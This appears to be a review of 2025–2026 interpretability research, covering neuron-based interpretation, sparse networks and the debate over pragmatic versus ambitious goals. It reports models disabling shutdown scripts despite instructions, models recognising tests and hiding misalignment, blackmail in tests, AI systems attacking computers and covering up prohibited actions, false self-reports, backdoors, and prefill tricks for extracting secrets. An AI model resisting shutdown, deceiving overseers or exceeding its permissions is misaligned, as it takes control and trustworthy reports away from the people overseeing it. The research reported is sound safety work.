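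Simulation is more demanding. The judge model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, within the range where the neuron is strongly active. The researchers then compare the effect of substituting these predicted values with the effect of ablating the neuron. The predicted values undid 73% of the damage that the best possible substitute could undo. For example, if ablation raised the loss on some passages by 0.010 and the best possible substitute could undo 0.008 of that, the predicted values would undo about 0.006. So the descriptions capture most of what the model uses the neuron for when the neuron is strongly active.

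The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that text matching a neuron's description does activate it, but not that nothing else does, because a neuron with a second meaning would activate just as strongly on text written for the first.

Random directions are an important control for all such results. Korznikov and colleagues had found that dictionary units with random encoders often had usable descriptions, so a neuron's legibility is evidence about neurons only if it exceeds that of a random direction in the same layer. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. The 95% in the detection test, however, comes from comparing passages and does not by itself show that neurons have an advantage over other directions.

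### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas most descriptions of neurons start from what activates them. Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens, which lists the words that a vector makes the model more likely to produce.

One reported example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of what activates it did not mention the name. The neuron also shows why poles matter, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the reversed output vector stands for "John".

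In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Each neuron has only one output vector, which it can add or subtract, so its output is bound to be more uniform than its inputs. That vector could still have stood for two unrelated things, but the low rate shows that it rarely does. The same output can, however, serve different purposes in different texts. For example, "John" is correct for both the password program and the Gospel, and other neurons have to represent which of them the text is about.

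The J-lens also limits the result, because a neuron that mainly prepares a later calculation or helps attention find an earlier word may have effects that no list of words describes.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs roughly kept their meaning across most layers. Researchers had worried that every layer might represent a concept in its own way, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher can use them to see how the model recalls the fact.

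### Neurons compared with trained tools

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keywords or a similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

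Dictionary units have the same weakness, but using neurons requires neither labels nor a trained dictionary. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods. This is encouraging because dictionary units had steered poorly on AxBench unless researchers selected them carefully, though the two results come from different tests.

Neurons also have a practical advantage for studying additional training, because each neuron in the new version of a model has a counterpart in the old one and researchers can compare them directly. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison for models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found that the additional training reused functions that neurons already had, which fits the explanation that emergent misalignment comes from characters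 already present in the model. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Cammarata uses "superposition" to mean that a network represents unrelated things with the same neurons because those things rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues defined it as representing more features than there are dimensions. Evidence that neurons don't mix unrelated things counts against Cammarata's kind of superposition in MLP layers, but it has little bearing on whether the residual stream represents more features than it has dimensions.

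Finding distinct meanings in single neurons may even support the idea that a network represents more meanings than it has dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 of their output vectors can be perpendicular to one another. If most neurons have their own distinct meaning, the network represents far more than 1,600 meanings, and their directions have to overlap. The number of distinct meanings could be much smaller than the number of neurons, because many neurons may write nearly the same thing, like the neurons in different layers that share a direction. But to avoid overlap, there could be at most 1,600 distinct meanings, or one for every 192 neurons.

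A clean neuron can still receive misleading input from the residual stream, and ablating it can still affect later neurons that respond to overlapping directions. Probes and steering vectors that work on the residual stream still have the same problems with interference. The new studies weaken the argument that researchers must resolve superposition in the stream before they can interpret anything, because the non-linear function and the gate in each neuron may already separate much of what the stream mixes.

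### A list of neurons

Treating neurons as the parts of a network is also a decomposition, and it avoids several defects of dictionaries. It has no reconstruction error. The units don't depend on the starting weights of a second network, and there is no sparsity penalty, which in a dictionary can lead a specific unit to take over cases from a general one. Researchers can still disagree about how to describe a neuron, but they are describing the same unit.

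However, the list covers only the MLPs, and a neuron's description does not explain how attention brought information to it. The list also does not show how the neurons produce an answer together. Nanda argues that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's definition of a mechanism has the same requirement, since it includes the operations and organisation of the parts. The subcircuits of Tigges and colleagues and the circuits of Arora and colleagues are attempts to describe how the parts operate and are organised.

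Cammarata expects the remaining neurons to become easier to explain, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can plausibly be doing, as solved words do in a crossword. He suggests that explaining a whole network might even be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts that nobody can name in advance. He calls this prospect highly speculative. Researchers could test whether the work gets easier by explaining some neurons in a small model, predicting from the connections what their neighbours do, and checking whether the predictions improve as more neurons are explained.

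## The dispute over what decomposition is for, December 2025 to December 2026

By the time Cammarata suggested that whole networks might be readable, two of the largest interpretability teams were moving away from the goal of fully understanding them. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025, and Anthropic's team explained a similar change a year later. Others, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, still defended full understanding as a goal. The two sides disagreed partly about what is possible and partly about what researchers should do while their understanding is incomplete.

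### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, hoping that a deep general understanding would eventually help make AI safe. They now pick problems they think people need to solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) arrives, and use whatever methods work.

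One reason was disappointment with the progress of the ambitious work, including their own. They saw no sign that dictionaries' reconstruction error would go away. Networks also compensate for damage, which makes ablation misleading. If one attention head supplies a fact and a second supplies it only when the first fails, ablating the first changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that head. Long tasks are also hard to explain because an attribution graph covers only one token, while a model that reasons at length and uses tools writes thousands, each chosen partly at random and then becoming input for the tokens that follow.

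Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks have some understandable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They think interpretability research has succeeded with the understandable structure and made little progress on the heuristics. They are willing to leave the heuristics unexplained, or to look for ways to limit their effects.

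By 2025, models sometimes cheated on tasks, deceived people or recognised that they were being tested, so researchers could study these problems directly instead of guessing what they would look like.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shaped its new approach. For much of 2024, it judged new designs by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active units. The designs improved, but the team could not say how low the error needed to be or what a dictionary that accurate would let anyone do. It learned more from practical tests, including those in which dictionary probes failed to beat simpler ones. Nanda and colleagues still value dictionaries for discovery, but recommend building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study.

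### Proxy tasks

A *proxy task* is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly. For example, if the goal is to find out how future models behave when they don't think they're being tested, researchers can take a current model that behaves differently in tests and try to remove that difference.

Anthropic had faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before its release, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers could therefore repair a safety test with little understanding of how Sonnet recognised it. But the vector might also have contained something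 related to misconduct, in which case steering would have caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but call it an important possibility to check.

A proxy task can also measure understanding. In the 2025 audit of a model with a hidden goal, the task was to identify that goal. The task can also be to test a prediction. For example, if a researcher claims that refusals depend on a single direction, ablating that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Nanda and colleagues prefer predictions about behaviour to claims about a dictionary unit and its label, because a unit can look convincing without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

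### Trying simple methods first

The team recommends starting with prompts, probes, steering and the model's written reasoning, and developing more complicated methods only if these fail. In its example test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a command-line environment. The model received a message that it would be shut down before finishing. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when asked to allow the shutdown.

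The researchers read Gemini's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They had explained the behaviour and confirmed their explanation without examining any activations. But the explanation may hold only for Gemini. Palisade, which studies AI risks, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

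The method also depends on the model writing down the considerations that matter, which models do not always do. Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it had obtained a cosine. The Gemini researchers partly guarded against this problem by changing the prompt to test their explanation.

### What room remains for curiosity

Nanda and colleagues also support exploratory projects that do not begin with a task, provided that researchers study realistic models and set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, after which they look for a way to test what they have found.

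One project they supervised began by comparing a model trained to reason with the *base model* it came from. The researchers gave both models text that the reasoning model had written and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed mainly at a few points, such as the word "Wait" at the start of a sentence where the reasoning model reconsiders. When the researchers supplied "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well, so they guessed that training had mostly taught the model when to reconsider. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supported their guess.

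Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives its researchers more freedom to follow their curiosity. Its work on the Assistant Axis began with the question "What is the Assistant?", which the researchers explored for a month or two without a definite goal. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Nanda and colleagues attribute the team's success partly to good judgment and partly to early access to new models, where there is more left to discover. They don't expect most researchers to have these advantages. Even so, Lindsey's team is one of the groups they most admire, and it did some of its best work without following their advice.

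### The case for the ambitious aim

Gao replied on 5 December 2025 with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal Google DeepMind's team had given up. A commenter on the team's post objected to asking in advance how research will be useful. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would probably have done worse work if they had considered only plans likely to succeed within ten years.

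The examples show that valuable research can have uses nobody could foresee, but they are successes picked in hindsight. They don't help anyone choose among today's undirected projects, most of which will not lead to comparable breakthroughs. Nanda and colleagues accept that their approach might miss some breakthroughs, and disagree among themselves about how much weight to give this risk. They want part of the field to keep doing basic science, but argue that it already attracts more researchers than it should because researchers enjoy it. They say it is hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering in particular has too many.

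The same commenter argued that an engineering approach might make models safer without anyone knowing beforehand that it would be enough, whereas with a successful scientific approach, we would know in advance. This is close to the difference between changing a model's behaviour and ruling a behaviour out. Another participant replied that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could still prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of this beforehand. These claims can both be true, and how much the missing assurance matters depends on how likely the unverified methods are to fail.

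Another objection, which Nanda and colleagues raise themselves, is that success on a proxy task can be mistaken for progress on the real problem. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly designed test and miss every lie the model plans more carefully. A subtler version of this problem arose in the work on Sonnet 4.5, where several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone. If the researchers had measured only what the model mentioned, they would have thought all these vectors equally successful and learned less about its behaviour.

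Proxy tasks may also stop working as models improve. Researchers can now sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". One commenter expected this to become less effective as models learn to notice the trick, and suggested testing methods on models trained to notice it. Nanda and colleagues prefer to study behaviour that arises without such training, because a specially trained model may have quirks that ordinary ones lack.

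These objections also apply to ambitious research, which needs its own measures. Finding a small circuit that reproduces an output is another proxy for understanding, and researchers could become very good at it without learning how a large model works.

### Training networks with few connections

The main technical evidence for the ambitious side comes from building networks that are easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Tracing an activation back through two layers would involve a million paths if every neuron had 1,000 inputs, but only 25 if every neuron had five.

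To find the circuit for a task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on that task. In one task, the model had to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One early neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. A person can check every step. Across the tasks they studied, the circuits were about one sixteenth as large as those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

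But a network of a given size becomes less capable as more of its weights are zero. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Such models also need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that interpretable designs would become efficient enough for the most capable models.

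### Limiting how many neurons are active

In *Sparse Transformer*, published in October, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) sparsify the activations without sparsifying the weights. Their main model, trained on short children's stories written by GPT-4, has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each. At every token position, each layer keeps its eight strongest activations and sets the others to zero, so a neuron has to be useful on its own or with very few others.

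A language model then judged from automatic descriptions whether passages would activate 100 random neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, about the same loss | 1,024 | none | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | none | 66.7% |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The wide ordinary network did little better than the narrow one, so most of the gain came from limiting the active neurons. But the sparse network needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary one to predict text equally well.

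Korznikov and colleagues estimated the trade-off from 35 networks with different widths and limits:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Here M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, and K is the number that may be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss slightly, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The researchers take this as a sign that larger sparse models might not lose much capability. But all 35 networks were small, and in the widest one with the strictest limit, almost 23% of the neurons had practically stopped activating, so the formula may not hold for much larger ones.

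The circuits were small. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with 98% probability. The probability was still about 93% with only 11 MLP neurons left active, and it fell to about 20% with only those 11 removed. One of the 11 neurons represented hunger. Forcing its activation to a strongly negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the original probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

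These were easy cases, since the model gave the next word a probability of at least 80% in all of them. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, so they do not show what attention contributed.

### Whether the findings apply to ordinary models

A readable circuit in a sparse network explains that network, but an ordinary model might do the same task differently. A network trained on children's stories is also unlikely to learn abstract reasoning or much about the world. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results from adapting their method to explain existing ordinary models, but so far the clearest explanations are of networks that researchers built to be easier to explain.

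Sparse networks may be more useful for testing methods, because researchers can check a dictionary against the networks' neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 units and eight active at a time, the same as the layer. The layer's output is a sum of eight directions from a fixed list, as the autoencoder assumes. The autoencoder rebuilt the output with an error of only 3.8%, but the average cosine between a neuron's output direction and the closest direction in the dictionary was 0.465. The transcoder reached 0.709.

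This supports the earlier argument that a dictionary can describe activations well and still divide them wrongly. It also gives researchers a reason to prefer methods that imitate a computation. The transcoder kept its advantage when the researchers changed its sparsity rule so that it no longer matched the layer. However, even 0.709 is far from an exact recovery.

In another experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer drew most of its activity from about 150 of the sparse ones. One of them combined sparse neurons related to parts of the body, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. So compression can produce the arbitrary mixtures that Cammarata thinks are rare in real networks. But the researchers had forced the small layer to copy a much larger one, so the experiment doesn't show how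 often such mixtures arise when a model learns directly from text.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team had long been the most prominent supporter of understanding networks through their features. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of description.

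One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the approach that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown will work less often, and researchers will have to study activations more.

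The other reason is that there is more to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. People wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time and what had led them to act that way. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

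The team still works on decomposition, though it is no longer its main programme. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* included a new variant of the sparse autoencoder from its fellowship programme. The variant's developers call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Other tools read activations without dividing them into a fixed list of parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Both copies are rewarded according to how well the second rebuilds the activation.

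During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. This makes the result more relevant to unknown problems than the 2025 audit, in which the successful teams could search the data. However, training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, which a false description could also do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings from the audit with other methods.

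### Disagreements about facts, time and priorities

The two company teams now have similar aims, but for different reasons. Nanda and colleagues stress how far researchers still are from full reverse-engineering, while Lindsey points to urgent new uses for interpretability. Gao still wants a complete account of how networks work. Google DeepMind's team would welcome one too, but it doubts anyone will have one soon and thinks safety can improve a good deal without it.

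Some of these differences are factual. One is whether the part of a network that nobody can yet explain consists of messy rules with no simpler description, or only looks that way because of poor tools and badly chosen units. Cammarata's results favour the second possibility for neurons, while the persistent error of dictionaries is consistent with both. Another is whether sparse training can produce capable models at a reasonable cost, which researchers could investigate by training larger sparse models. A third is whether methods that work on today's proxy tasks will work on later models. Researchers could start to answer this by choosing a method now and testing it unchanged on each new generation.

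How well researchers need to understand a network for safety is also partly a factual question. Nobody has shown whether dangerous behaviour always leaves traces in the part of a network that researchers can interpret, or whether it can depend entirely on the rest.

Part of the disagreement is about time. A programme that needs fifteen years is of little use to someone who expects dangerous systems in three. Nanda and colleagues want results within about ten years and give extra weight to work that would produce them in two to five. Their case depends only partly on these dates, since they would want frequent tests even if AGI were twenty years away. They believe frequent tests help research make progress, and the Newton and Darwin argument is a direct objection to that belief.

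The remaining question is how to divide people and money. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering one bet among several and do not ask everyone to stop, so someone could accept all their factual claims and still want more researchers pursuing it. The best choice also depends on where a researcher works. Anthropic's researchers can study Claude before its release and investigate incidents that outsiders cannot. A university group without that access might contribute more by studying small sparse networks, even if it agreed with both companies about which problems are most urgent.
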